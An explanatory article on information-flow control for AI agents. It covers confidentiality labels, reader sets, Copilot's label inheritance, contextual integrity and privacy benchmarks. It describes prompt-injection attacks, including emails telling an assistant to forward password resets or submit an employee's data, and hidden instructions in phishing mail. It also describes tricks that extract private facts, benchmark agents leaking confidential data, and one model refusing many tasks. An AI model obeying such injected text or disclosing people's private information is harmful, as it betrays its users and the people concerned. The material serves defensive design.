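# Which properties of content should travel with it when AI agents move data between contexts

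## How agents move text, and what is lost on the way

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools such as email, web search or a shell (a program that executes typed commands). Much of what people ask agents to do is moving text. An agent reads an email and posts a summary in a team chat, or reads a private file and fills in a record in a database. Each of these places keeps information about its text alongside the text. An email has a sender and a list of recipients, and a company document may have a label that restricts who can read it. An agent that copies the words usually leaves most of this information behind, so the next reader cannot tell who wrote the text or who was meant to read it. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on keeping such information attached to data, in a field called information-flow control. Language models make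 this harder because a model draws on all of its input at once, and its output does not show which part came from where.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software adds the user's request to the prompt, a longer text that also contains standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The prompt is converted into a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens from these, and the software turns them back into text, which is either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, and a single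 request can take hundreds of calls.

A model's context is the text it receives with each query. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the coding agent Copilot CLI, and Bolin both describe including the full history, with all earlier tool results, in every query. An email that the agent read at its third step is therefore still in the context at its thirtieth, when the agent may be writing to someone else. Each model has a maximum context length. Bolin explains that as a Codex conversation nears a set limit, the software replaces the history with a shorter list of items representing it. From then on, the output may depend on an email whose wording is no longer in the context.

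Some structure survives. Codex gives each message in the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and records tool results as tool results. But one tool result may contain five emails from five people, and the role does not separate them. The model also does not treat these labels as firm boundaries. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

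### Alex's inbox

An office example shows most of the difficulties. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a worker, Alex, asks an agent to deal with the unanswered mail in an inbox. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The inbox could also contain a third message, from a stranger, with a command addressed to Alex's agent.

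Suppose Alex's company uses Gmail, and an agent brings Priya's email into the prompt. Google's *REST Resource* lists what Gmail stores for each message. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists what an agent gets when it fetches a conversation through Google's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

| What surrounds Priya's words | In the mail system | In the agent tool's default output |
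|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipients | The message's full set of header lines | Addresses and display names, in separate fields |
| Time | The date header, plus the time at which Google accepted the message | One date |
| Thread | A thread identifier and the reply headers | The thread's messages in order of time |
| The company's classification label | A field of its own | No field |
| Layout and links | A tree of parts, including any HTML version | Plain text; HTML only on request |

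The missing classification label matters most for Priya. Companies use such labels to mark a message as, say, Public or Highly Confidential. Microsoft's office software has an equivalent, which Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares to a stamp that stays with the content wherever someone saves it, because the label is stored in the metadata of the file or email. A sentence that an agent copies out of the file has no metadata, so the label follows it only if the software on the way reads the label and passes it on. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, recognises these labels. Google's mail tool returns a list of label identifiers, but they refer to inbox labels such as "starred" or "unread" and don't indicate confidentiality.

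Plain text also makes it harder to tell who wrote what. A mail program marks the quoted part of a reply with an indent or a coloured bar, but plain text keeps at most an angle bracket at the start of the line. If Priya quotes a supplier, the supplier's words may look like hers.

Even the fields that get through are no longer reliably separate from the message text. The tool returns Priya's address in a field reserved for the sender, and a program can read the address from that field alone. The model receives the field's name and contents as ordinary tokens, and a stranger can produce nearly the same tokens by typing a false sender line into the body of a message. The remaining fields are lost when the agent writes its own text. If its reply to Marco contains the words "sales are up on last quarter", those words don't show that the information came from Priya or that she wrote only to Alex.

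### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The stranger's message is a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in content an agent will read, in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text as a database command when it should treat the text as data. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker directly tricks the model into embarrassing output.

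His invented example is an email that greets the assistant, asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages to an outside address and delete the originals, and thanks it for doing a great job. Real attacks are written more carefully. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a message that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like an ordinary email about a company restructuring until it says the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests against ChatGPT where the user had asked for research into the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI adds that most attacks it now sees fail because the model refuses. It does not expect input filters to stop the rest, since recognising a message like this one is about as hard as recognising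 a lie.

Attackers also write for two readers at once. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox, which could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sender field arrived intact but was misleading, because the "From" and "To" lines gave the same mailbox and so made the email look like internal mail. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

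Security engineers analyse such attacks in terms of sources, where data enters the agent, and sinks, where an action can do harm. According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that is dangerous when misused. Lecture slides from UT Austin include emails, web pages and stale files among the sources, and the shell, the network and cloud services among the sinks. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

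Willison calls three conditions for data theft the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to content that an attacker could have written, and it has some way to send data out. Alex's agent meets all three with a single mail tool if that tool can send as well as read. Even loading an image from a web address can send data out, because the address can contain the stolen text.

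Willison advises ordinary users to avoid the combination. He has little faith in products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. Taken literally, his advice would rule out an agent that answers mail. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog suggests a less drastic rule. It argues that the danger of a tool that searches email depends on what else is in the session. The software could therefore treat the session as tainted once a tool brings in untrusted content, and require stricter approval from then on. Microsoft applies the idea to a known attack on coding agents, in which a report filed in a public code repository contains text telling the agent to post information from a private repository as a public comment. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent may not post in public if its context contains both untrusted and private material, but it can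 finish its task unattended if it has touched only public repositories or only private ones.

The trifecta does not help with Marco's case, however, because he planted no command. He asked a colleague a question, and a helpful agent with Priya's email in its context might answer it. A model that resisted every injection could still make this mistake. Preventing it requires a record of who may read Priya's figures.

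### Labels, ordering and the join

Such a record is a label, a machine-readable statement about a piece of data. Software keeps the label outside the text and checks it before doing anything with the data. Confidentiality labels record who may read the data, and integrity labels record whether someone untrusted could have written or influenced it.

The theory dates from 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* described a system in which every piece of data belongs to a security class. A flow relation orders the classes, with A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. The simplest case has two classes, unconfidential and confidential, and one rule, that confidential information must not flow into an unconfidential place. The classes need not form a single ranking. Denning also considers a system with medical, financial and criminal records, in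 which a result combining medical and financial information may go only to places cleared for both.

Denning gives a combination of data the least restrictive class into which all its parts may flow, known as their least upper bound or join. Suppose a system lets a program store the sum a + b in some place but forbids it to store a there. The program can still store a there by setting b to zero and storing the sum. A combination must therefore be at least as restricted as each of its parts. It need not be more restricted than that, because if a and b may each flow into a place separately, keeping their combination out gains nothing.

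Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule for agents in one line. If an agent derives z from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ℓ stands for the label and ⊔ for the join. Public joined with secret gives secret. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, which means that "untrusted" stands *above* "trusted" in the order; the order ranks labels by how much they restrict, and untrusted data is the more restricted kind. Where the label is a list of permitted readers, the join keeps only the people who are on both lists.

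For a language model, x and y are everything in the context, and the join of all those labels is the context label. This includes the label of an email the agent never quoted, because information can also move through what Denning's paper calls implicit flow. Take the instruction "if a is zero, set b to zero", where b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. Similarly, whether the agent writes to Marco at all may depend on what Priya wrote, even if the message contains none of her words.

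An agent system applies the theory in three steps, which Microsoft calls labelling, propagating and checking. The software labels each email as it comes in, Priya's as confidential and the stranger's as untrusted. It updates the context label after every tool result, so a draft that the agent writes after reading both emails is labelled confidential and untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy engine, an ordinary program separate from the model, compares the labels with the rule for that tool. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, the call passes if the labels of the context and of each argument are no higher than the rule permits. Otherwise the engine blocks the call or asks Alex. The draft to Marco fails the check because it derives from confidential content that Marco may not read. Forwarding the password-reset messages also fails, because an untrusted context may not trigger such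 a consequential action.

The main attraction of this method is that the engine gives the same verdict on the same labels, however persuasive the stranger's email is. This holds only if the model plays no part in setting the labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as untrusted and includes the labels, and the code that updates them, among the parts of the system that an attacker must not be able to tamper with. The paper also acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy was right. In practice, because each join can only add restrictions, an agent that reads a whole inbox soon has a context label that lets it do very little without asking.

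### The question for each property

Denning's classes were mainly about secrecy. An email has other properties, such as its authorship, the terms on which the author shared it, how much authority its commands carry, and its layout. As with secrecy, each property raises the questions of whether it should stay the same, change form, or disappear when an agent moves the content, and who decides.

The inbox example suggests that the answers will differ. Priya's recipient list cannot simply carry over, because the people who should see a reply that draws on two emails may not be the same as those who should see either email. Alex may well want to know that the stranger's message contains a command, so a summary can include the command's wording, but the agent should not treat it as an instruction to obey. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends stripping the hidden text from the phishing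 emails before the content reaches an AI system, but a program that strips all markup also removes the signs that separate a quotation from the message around it.

The people who might decide include Priya as the author, Alex as the recipient, their employer and the developer of the mail tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that an authorised user, an administrator or a developer sets the policy, and that outside content cannot widen anyone's permissions. This prevents a stranger from changing the policy, but it does not settle what should happen when Alex wants to pass on something that Priya would rather keep between the two of them.

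## Confidentiality: who may read the content and what is made from it

Confidentiality has the most exact rules of the properties discussed here. A confidentiality label can be a level on a scale, such as Public or Confidential, or a reader set, which lists the people who may read the data. When an agent combines text from several people, the two kinds of label restrict the combined text differently.

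### Levels and reader sets

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define both kinds for FIDES, a Microsoft research system that tracks labels inside an agent. The join of two levels is the higher one, and the join of two reader sets is their intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A confidentiality label can be the set of users who may read the content. If user A may not read one document and user D may not read another, neither may read a text made from both. A smaller set is more restrictive, and a set that contains every user amounts to "public".

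Levels are easy for people to apply, and a company needs only a handful. But suppose Alex's company marks both Priya's email and Marco's as Confidential, and lets all staff read material at that level. A reply that draws on both emails is then Confidential too, so Marco may read it, including the sales figures. Unlike a level, a reader set can record that Priya wrote only to Alex. Software can often fill in reader sets automatically from the recipients of an email or the members of a chat.

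Microsoft works through the case with reader sets. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

An agent may send data only if the set of recipients, R, is contained in the data's reader set, S (R ⊆ S). Here R is {Marco} and S is {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply unless Alex approves it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the email's readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the reply's readers would have been {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could have sent the reply without Alex's approval.

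The intersection also removes Priya. After reading Marco's question, the agent can't write back to her without asking Alex, because its message might reveal that Marco asked about the figures.

With more emails, the readers shrink quickly. Suppose Alex wants to send the sales team a summary of five messages.

| Email | Its readers | Who may read a summary of the emails so far |
|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | All 200 staff | All 200 staff |
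| Sales team update | Alex, Priya, Marco, Lena, Tomas | Alex, Priya, Marco, Lena, Tomas |
| Plans for a client visit | Alex, Priya, Lena | Alex, Priya, Lena |
| Priya's sales preview | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's question | Alex, Marco | Alex |

Each new email either shrinks the set of people who may read the summary or leaves it unchanged. If each of 20 colleagues had an even chance of being on any given email, the expected number on all five would be 20 × (1/2)⁵, which is less than one. Real correspondence is not random, and everyone on a long thread among the same people may read a summary of it. But usually only Alex may read a summary of a whole inbox. That is fine if Alex just wants to read it, but the same label then applies to whatever the agent writes next.

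The rule for sending limits the damage from prompt injection, because the agent can send a message only to people who were entitled to its contents. It does not prevent the injection, since, as Costa and colleagues point out, a stranger's command can still influence what the agent does.

### Permission to open a file

Office software already has access control, which checks whether Alex may open a file but not who will receive what Alex's agent makes from it. Priya's email passes the check because she sent it to Alex, whether or not Marco may see what the agent makes from it.

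Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on access control, showing employees only company data that they already have permission to view, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). In the TikTok sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job to end in February. The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity told John that the firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. Employees can often open files that nobody meant them to see, because a colleague once gave all staff access to a site or created a public link, or because the company has not checked for years what each group can open. According to Bargury, permission systems depended on curious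 employees eventually giving up their search, which agents don't do.

Reader sets would not have protected that file. If the software takes the reader set from the file's permissions, and the whole company has permission, the employee is in the set and the software allows the flow. The words "Don't Share" are in the file name, which policy engines don't check. Information-flow control that restricts data to a list of readers can't detect that the list is too long.

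A correct list is also not enough if the software checks only one person against it. Channel Agent answers questions in Microsoft Teams group channels. According to Microsoft's documentation, it checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone in the channel, so it may summarise a document that some members cannot open. Microsoft warns the person who asks that this can happen and lets administrators turn the agent off.

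Microsoft's research prototype has a stricter sample rule for posting to a Teams channel. The rule fetches the current list of members and, if any of them are not in the message's reader set, prompts the user and identifies those people. It makes an exception when nothing untrusted has entered the context, because Costa and colleagues reason that a wider audience can then be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is doubtful in a case like Marco's. If the company counts mail from colleagues as trusted, the exception would let the agent post Priya's figures in a channel that Marco reads.

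### Sensitivity labels in Copilot

The sensitivity labels that Microsoft's office software puts on files and emails are levels that can have a reader list attached. An administrator gives each label a priority number, usually higher for more sensitive content, and can make the label encrypt the file so that only certain people or teams can open it. The encryption settings separate the right to view a file from the right to extract (copy out) its text. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot summarises an encrypted file only for a user who has both rights, and a user who may only view the file gets a link to it. A reader list alone cannot distinguish between reading a document and making something from it.

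When Copilot creates a Word document, a presentation or an email from a labelled file, the new item inherits the file's label and protection settings. If the item draws on several sources, Microsoft applies the label with the highest priority. In an example from its training material, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief about competitors becomes Highly Confidential. The same rule covers Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long tasks that span several applications.

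In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a conversation about an invented company acquisition into a Word report. The report was labelled Highly Confidential, although Kusenberg had never used the label menu. Kusenberg calls this "classification by provenance" because the software takes the label from the sources without judging the content afresh.

Microsoft's documentation also covers less simple cases.

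| Situation | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| The destination has a lower-priority label, even one that a person chose | The inherited label replaces it |
| The destination has a higher-priority label | The destination keeps its own |
| Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only | Copilot does not add the text |
| The source is a chat message in a team labelled Confidential | The message has no label to pass on |
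| The source has encryption that its author set up person by person | Copilot cannot pass on the label, and the user cannot send the data to the new item |
| The source has no label | The output has none, unless the application or a company policy adds one |

Withholding the text when the label cannot follow is the cautious choice, and it fits the theory well. Chat messages are the weak point, because Microsoft's software attaches a team's label to the team and not to its messages. A company that labels a whole team Confidential probably expects the label to cover what people write there. Whether a result has a label can also depend on where someone saves it. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that an audio summary takes the strictest label of its sources when it is saved to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, but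 has no label while it stays in a Copilot notebook.

Copilot displays the highest-priority label among the data it used for a chat answer. Microsoft says this is to educate the user about how sensitive the data is. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* adds that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses, so the label shown with an answer is a notice to the reader, whereas a new file inherits its label. The user can replace the inherited label, or remove it if the company does not make labelling mandatory.

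The priority numbers put all labels in a single ranking, which can expose restricted content to the wrong readers. Suppose one label restricts files to the finance department, another restricts files to the legal department, and the legal label has the higher number. Under Microsoft's rule, a document made from one file of each kind gets the legal label, so lawyers can read material from a finance file they are not allowed to open. Intersecting the two sets of permitted readers would avoid this by admitting only people who belong to both departments, as in Denning's example of medical and financial records.

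### What data-loss rules check

Inheritance labels what Copilot produces. Administrators write data-loss-prevention rules to keep material out of Copilot. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled Highly Confidential even though no Copilot rule applies to that label.

Microsoft's documentation describes two kinds of check. One looks at the labels on files and emails, and stops Copilot from using the content of any item with a listed label. The other scans the user's typed prompt for sensitive data such as passport or credit card numbers, and either stops Copilot from answering or keeps the prompt out of web searches. The checks do not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or the contents of files that a user uploads with a prompt. They originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but Microsoft's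 *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April 2026 they would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them.

A blocked file can still appear among an answer's citations. For most files this is harmless and helps users know where to look, but a title like "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" reveals much of the secret.

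In early 2026 the label check itself failed. John reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though companies had rules to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Microsoft has since fixed the fault. TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* reports Microsoft's reply that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see.

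That reply is sufficient by the standard of access control, because the emails belonged to the users who asked. But the companies had set a different rule, that Copilot should not process such emails for anyone, and it processed them anyway. The labels were all in place and correct, but in two folders the code that should have acted on them did not.

### Missing and wrong labels

Most of these protections work only if somebody has labelled the source. If nobody has, an agent can turn a sensitive file into an unlabelled summary without breaking any rule. Copilot Chat also does not recognise labels on data that comes from outside Microsoft's products through plugins and connectors. In its guidance, Microsoft leaves each organisation to decide how inheritance should work for agents that use such sources.

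One remedy is a default label. The owner of a document library in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, can set a label that the software applies to every unprotected Office or PDF file there, and Microsoft (2025) notes that Copilot's output can then inherit it. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft's researchers suggest treating the results as private if the tool requires a login. Such defaults are crude. For example, the lunch menu on a company's internal site may also require a login, and an agent that treats the menu as private will ask Alex for approval before sending it to a visitor. Defaulting to public would avoid that request but expose everything that people forgot to label.

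Another remedy is to detect sensitive content directly. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports a planned control that would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive, even without a label. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

Under the highest-label rule, a source whose label is too high raises the label of everything made from it, and those documents can pass the error on. A label that is too low affects the output only when no other source has a higher one, in which case the output is as exposed as the source.

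A combination of correctly labeled sources may still get too low a label. Copilot at Work's *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a newsletter article, argues that a document drawn from several files can deserve a higher classification than any of them. Denning's theory implies otherwise, since a person who may read each file could combine them anyway. The theory is right about what a reader could learn in principle, but Bargury's point about friction also applies here. When assembling the pieces took weeks, few people did it, and an agent can do it in seconds. A compilation is also more valuable to a thief than its scattered parts. The join gives the least restriction that the sources require, and a company may have good reason to add more.

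### Paraphrases and single facts

A confidentiality label has to carry over to any paraphrase of the content. Marco is not allowed to know how sales went, and "it was a good quarter" would reveal that as surely as Priya's own sentence. A filter that compared the reply with her email word for word would find nothing to block. This is the main argument for basing a text's label on its sources, as Copilot does for new files, instead of on its wording.

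A confidentiality label on a whole email also restricts the harmless facts in it. Priya's email might mention that Thursday's meeting has moved to the second floor. Marco needs to know this, but the label stops the agent from telling him.

Labelling the parts of a message separately would help. Microsoft does this for meeting invitations, where the label covers the body but not the date, time or recipients. If a user asks Copilot Chat which meetings are on Monday, the answer has no label, but if they ask about the agenda, it does. This split is based on the invitation's layout, not the sensitivity of its contents, so the recipients are left unlabelled even when they are the most sensitive part, as they may be in an invitation to discuss redundancies.

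Costa and colleagues propose considering how much information an answer can hold. In FIDES, a quarantined model (a second model with no tools) reads the restricted text and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit, a choice from a short list holds a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. The system records the format in the label, so a policy can allow small answers where it would block free text.

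This protects against prompt injection better than it protects secrets. An attacker can do little with one bit, but "Are sales up on last quarter?" also takes one bit to answer, and that answer may be all Marco wanted. Twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million, enough to identify a sales figure below a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

If the agent answers all of Marco's questions except the one about sales, he can guess that there is something to hide. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, and FIDES does not prevent it. Costa and colleagues accept the leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read a secret.

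The size of a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether Marco should have it. Alex would consider what Marco might do with it and why Priya shared it, but a list of who may read it includes neither.

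## The terms on which information was shared

Suppose Tomas emails his colleague Alex and their manager, Lena, to say that he is having an operation in March and will be away for three weeks. He wants them to arrange cover. Alex's agent drafts a plan for Lena that mentions the operation, and she reassigns Tomas's clients. In December, Lena is writing performance reviews and asks Alex how everyone on the team did this year. The agent searches Alex's mailbox and replies that Tomas missed most of March after an operation. Lena received the original email, so a check against the email's reader set would allow both messages. Tomas would object only to the December message, because he did not share his medical news to help Lena judge his work.

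### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, can express Tomas's objection, which a reader set cannot. Nissenbaum developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which earlier theories handled badly. On this view, gathering or passing on information is proper when it fits the norms of the social setting. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting. In medical care, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would be unhappy if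 the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

Following Nissenbaum's later work, researchers now usually describe a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which someone passed the information on). A flow is proper only if all five fit the norms. The agent's two messages about Tomas have the same sender, recipient, subject and type of information, but the December message is improper because it breaks the transmission principle, which was that Lena would use the news to arrange cover.

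Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into formal logic. Positive norms describe what people may send, and negative norms describe what they may not. In simplified form, the rule is

send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

In Barth and colleagues' logic, when one party sends another a message containing a given type of information about a person, the message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. A message that no positive norm covers is therefore improper, even if nothing forbids it. Norms can also refer to past and future events. For example, a norm could let a manager receive an employee's medical news only if the employee agreed beforehand, and require the manager to delete it once the employee is back at work. Barth and colleagues found the logic expressive enough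 for many of the privacy rules in US laws on health, financial and children's data. Later versions also represent the purpose of a message.

### Facts to keep from the original sharing

When Alex's agent writes to Lena in December, the software can read the sender and the recipient from the tool call. It can find the other three parameters only if they have been stored since March. The table lists these facts, and its last column extends the join to them so that a text made from several sources complies with the terms of each.

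| Fact | What goes wrong without it | What to keep when combining sources |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nobody knows whose interests are at stake or whom to ask | All the subjects |
| Type of information | Medical news looks like any other remark about work | All the types, and any new one that the combination reveals |
| Purpose | A cover plan and a performance review look alike | Only the purposes that every source allows |
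| Expiry | The agent can still use the note years later | The earliest date |
| Promises to the person who shared it | The agent breaks a promise that Alex made | All the promises |

The subject of a message is often someone other than its author. If Priya emails Alex about Marco's divorce, the header names Priya and Alex, but Marco has the most to lose. Many messages also have several subjects. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 97 short stories about data such as group photos and shared calendars. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when asked to name the people other than the main subject. The models tested were open ones from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are far behind current models, so the exact scores matter less than the kind of mistake.

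The type of information can change as an agent works. A calendar entry with a street address is location information, but it becomes medical information once someone notices that the address is a cancer clinic. An agent that combines these two facts should label the result as medical, even though neither source had that label.

The transmission principle is the hardest fact to record because people seldom state it. The system in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) instead records who created each piece of data, in what setting and for what purpose, and checks later flows against that record.

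An older proposal, "sticky policies", binds the conditions to the data itself. Researchers at IBM and Hewlett-Packard developed it in the early 2000s for personal data that passes from one company to another. In one version, the sender encrypts the data and attaches a machine-readable policy. A trusted third party releases the key only to a recipient that commits to the policy, and so has a record of who accepted which conditions. But once a recipient has decrypted the data, no technical measure forces it to follow the policy. With agents, the software would also have to copy the policy to everything the agent writes after reading the email, as with a confidentiality label.

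### How recent agents behave

Most agents have no such record and must infer the terms from the text they are given. Researchers test how well agents do this by placing private facts next to the facts a task requires.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. In each of its 117 scenarios, none of which involves an attack, the agent's message must include certain items and leave out others. The 15 agents tested leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios on average, with rates from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at completing the tasks, including every required item in 96.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of them.

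In October 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background-check record that the hiring manager did not need. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, but the share of tasks in which they leaked information ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The same model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program, so the software around a model also affects how much it discloses.

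These rates overstate everyday risk because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The differences between types of information are more instructive. In AgentCIScope, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card numbers. A card number is sensitive almost everywhere, so an agent can learn to withhold it without considering who is asking or why. Whether a colleague may see Alex's hotel booking depends on the terms on which it was shared, and agents did badly with information of this kind.

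Moderate leak rates add up when an agent does a series of tasks. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving in between. The most careful of six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 52.9% of whole sequences. That is close to the 51% expected if failures were independent (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51). Depending on the model, 85.6% to 92.3% of leaks occurred on tasks that the agent otherwise completed, so a user who checks only whether the work got done would miss them.

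What an agent discloses also depends on where it is writing. In *Got a Secret?* (May 2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa ran 2,533 agents for 25 simulated days on a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Each agent had a private profile of nearly a hundred invented facts about its user. A reply disclosed something private 12.8% of the time when it followed a reply that had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it followed one that had not.

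The researchers interpret this as social contagion. Some of the difference may instead come from the topics. Leaks were much more common in a community for introductions (over 16%) than in technical ones (under 2%), and they would cluster there even if agents never imitated each other. In either case, the agents seem to have taken their norms from where they were writing. If Alex's team were discussing their health in a group chat, an agent might mention Tomas's operation, even though he had shared the news on narrower terms.

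### Knowing a norm and acting on it

An agent may leak information because it misjudges what is proper to share, or because it never considers the question. Hussain and colleagues describe PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which models' answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict how the models acted when carrying out a task.

Goel and Gurevych's attempts to reduce leaks suggest the same. They told three agents to name the recipient and list the appropriate norms before writing anything. The share of attempted scenarios with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share in which the agents included all the required items rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The agents had received no new facts about the people involved, so they must already have been able to make many of these distinctions.

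A general reminder achieves much less. When Staab and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the user's privacy, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. On Priyanshu and colleagues' site, an instruction not to disclose private information cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

PrivacyFlow makes the agent work through the judgement in steps before it acts. A planner lists each piece of data the task requires, with its subject, sensitivity, origin and purpose. A second model works out what each recipient could infer by combining the data with what they already know. In a pilot test, for example, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A third model compares each flow with the norms of its original setting,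 and a fourth decides whether to proceed, block the action or ask the user. Across the six models, the share of sequences without a leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the extra reasoning made a sequence take 3.9 times as long and use 2.9 times as many tokens. With GPT-5.4, the system consulted a simulated user on 89.4% of tasks, which leaves little of the work to the agent. No program enforces the approved plan, so the model that carries it out can still send something else.

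### Registering records and checking outgoing calls

Guidance is even less reliable when someone sets out to mislead the agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) shows how to do this without prompt injection. In its running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants to learn it. The agent's prompt tells it to get Mark's consent whenever someone requests information about him, so Emily avoids making a request. She shares a page of notes with a blank section for Jane, and the agent fills it in. Or she shares a list of true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors, and whatever remains is true. Across 105 scenarios of this kind, the blank section extracted 52.2% of the private items and the list 75.6%.

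Their defence, FlowSeal, does not rely on the agent to notice that it is disclosing something. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the software registers each sensitive record with its subject, its category, its text and the people permitted to receive it.
2. The software keeps track of which records the agent has read, and gives any text made from them the join of their limits.
3. A program intercepts every tool call that would write or share something outside. It allows the call if the subject has approved the recipient, and blocks it if the subject has banned them.
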